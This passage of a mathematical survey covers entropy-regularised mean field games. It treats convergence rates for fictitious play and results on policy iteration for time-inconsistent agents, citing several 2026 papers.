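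With an entropy term, agents control the rates at which they jump between effort levels, so the regularised problem is a jump game on finitely many states. Liang and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium. By letting $\tau$ go to zero, they obtain a relaxed equilibrium of the original race, which may have no deterministic equilibrium.

The Lasry–Lions condition takes a simple form in this game. Let $F(t)$ and $G(t)$ be the shares that have finished by time $t$ in two populations, and let $F_z=(1-z)G+zF$ be a mixture of them. For a smooth prize function, integration by parts gives

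$$\int\bigl(w(F)-w(G)\bigr)\,d(F-G)=-\frac12\int_0^1\!\!\int w''(F_z)\,(F-G)^2\,dF_z\,dz.$$

The right side is never positive if $w$ is convex, that is, if the prize falls fastest among the first finishers. Liang and colleagues prove that in this case the regularised equilibrium is unique and fictitious play converges to it.

A calculation for monotone games with one decision shows why entropy helps discrete fictitious play. Let $\varphi_n$ be the exploitability of the average policy in the regularised game after $n$ rounds. The continuous-time argument from earlier still applies, apart from an error due to the finite step:

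$$\varphi_{n+1}\le\Bigl(1-\frac1{n+1}\Bigr)\varphi_n+\frac{C}{(n+1)^2}.$$

Multiplying by $n+1$ and adding up the rounds gives $\varphi_n\le(\varphi_1+C\log n)/n$, a rate of $\log(n)/n$.

The constant $C$ is finite because the softmax response changes gradually, and $C$ grows like $1/\tau$. Without entropy no such constant exists, and fictitious play can be arbitrarily slow. Entropy adds a bias of at most $\tau\log|A|$ in the original game, so choosing $\tau$ of order $\sqrt{\log(n)/n}$ gives an exploitability of the same order there. Up to a logarithmic factor, this is the $1/\sqrt n$ rate that Perrin and colleagues conjectured for discrete fictitious play.

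### Agents who disagree with their future selves

Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay in days. On day 0, it prefers 15 units on day 11 to 10 units on day 10, since $15/12$ exceeds $10/11$. On day 10, it prefers the 10 units at once, since $15/2$ is less than 10. These preferences are time-inconsistent, because the plan the agent prefers on day 0 is no longer the one it prefers on day 10.

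A common solution treats the agent's present and future selves as players in a game, so even a single agent faces an equilibrium problem. In equilibrium, no self can gain by changing its action while the later selves follow the policy.

Policy iteration evaluates the current policy and replaces each action distribution with the softmax response to the resulting values. For an agent with time-consistent preferences, every round improves the value, and convergence proofs rely on this. With time-inconsistent preferences, a round can make a self worse off, because each self responds to the old behaviour of the later selves while they change their behaviour at the same time.

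*Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (Huang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves that policy iteration still converges exponentially fast for a single agent with a finite horizon. The proof shows that the differences between successive value functions shrink geometrically. It does not assume that an equilibrium exists, so it also establishes existence. The theorem requires that actions affect the drift of the state but not its volatility.

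The finite horizon makes this result less surprising. In discrete time with $T$ decisions, the last self's response does not depend on the other selves, so it is correct after one round. The response of the self before it is correct after two rounds, and the whole policy is correct after $T$. This backward order is lost when there is a population, because earlier actions determine the mean field that later selves face.

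*Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Mean Field Games* (Bayraktar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that regularised equilibria exist and that a subsequence converges to a relaxed equilibrium of the original game. As the temperature falls, policies may alternate between actions more and more rapidly, so that only their averages converge. The proof must therefore show separately that the limiting policy generates the limiting population. The paper also proves that policy iteration is a contraction, under much stronger assumptions than existence needs, namely that the horizon is short and the final reward depends only weakly on the population.

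Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, give an explicit error bound for a single agent in discrete time with an infinite horizon. With strong enough discounting, the policy after $n$ rounds is an $\varepsilon_n$-equilibrium of the original problem, in a weighted sense that allows for unbounded rewards, with

$$\varepsilon_n\le C\Bigl[\tau(1+|\log\tau|)+\Bigl(\frac{\kappa}{\tau}\Bigr)^{n-1}d_0\Bigr].$$

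Here $d_0$ is the initial error in the values, and $\kappa$ depends on the discounting and the problem's bounds. The first term is the bias from regularisation. It contains $|\log\tau|$ because actions are continuous, and the entropy of a density falls without bound as the density concentrates around one action.

The second term vanishes with more rounds only if $\tau>\kappa$, so for a problem with $\kappa<1$ the bound cannot guarantee an error below $C\kappa(1+|\log\kappa|)$, however long the algorithm runs. Cao and Wang also construct a two-state example with weak discounting in which the regularised equilibrium is unique but policy iteration alternates between two policies, as the crowd does in the left–right game.
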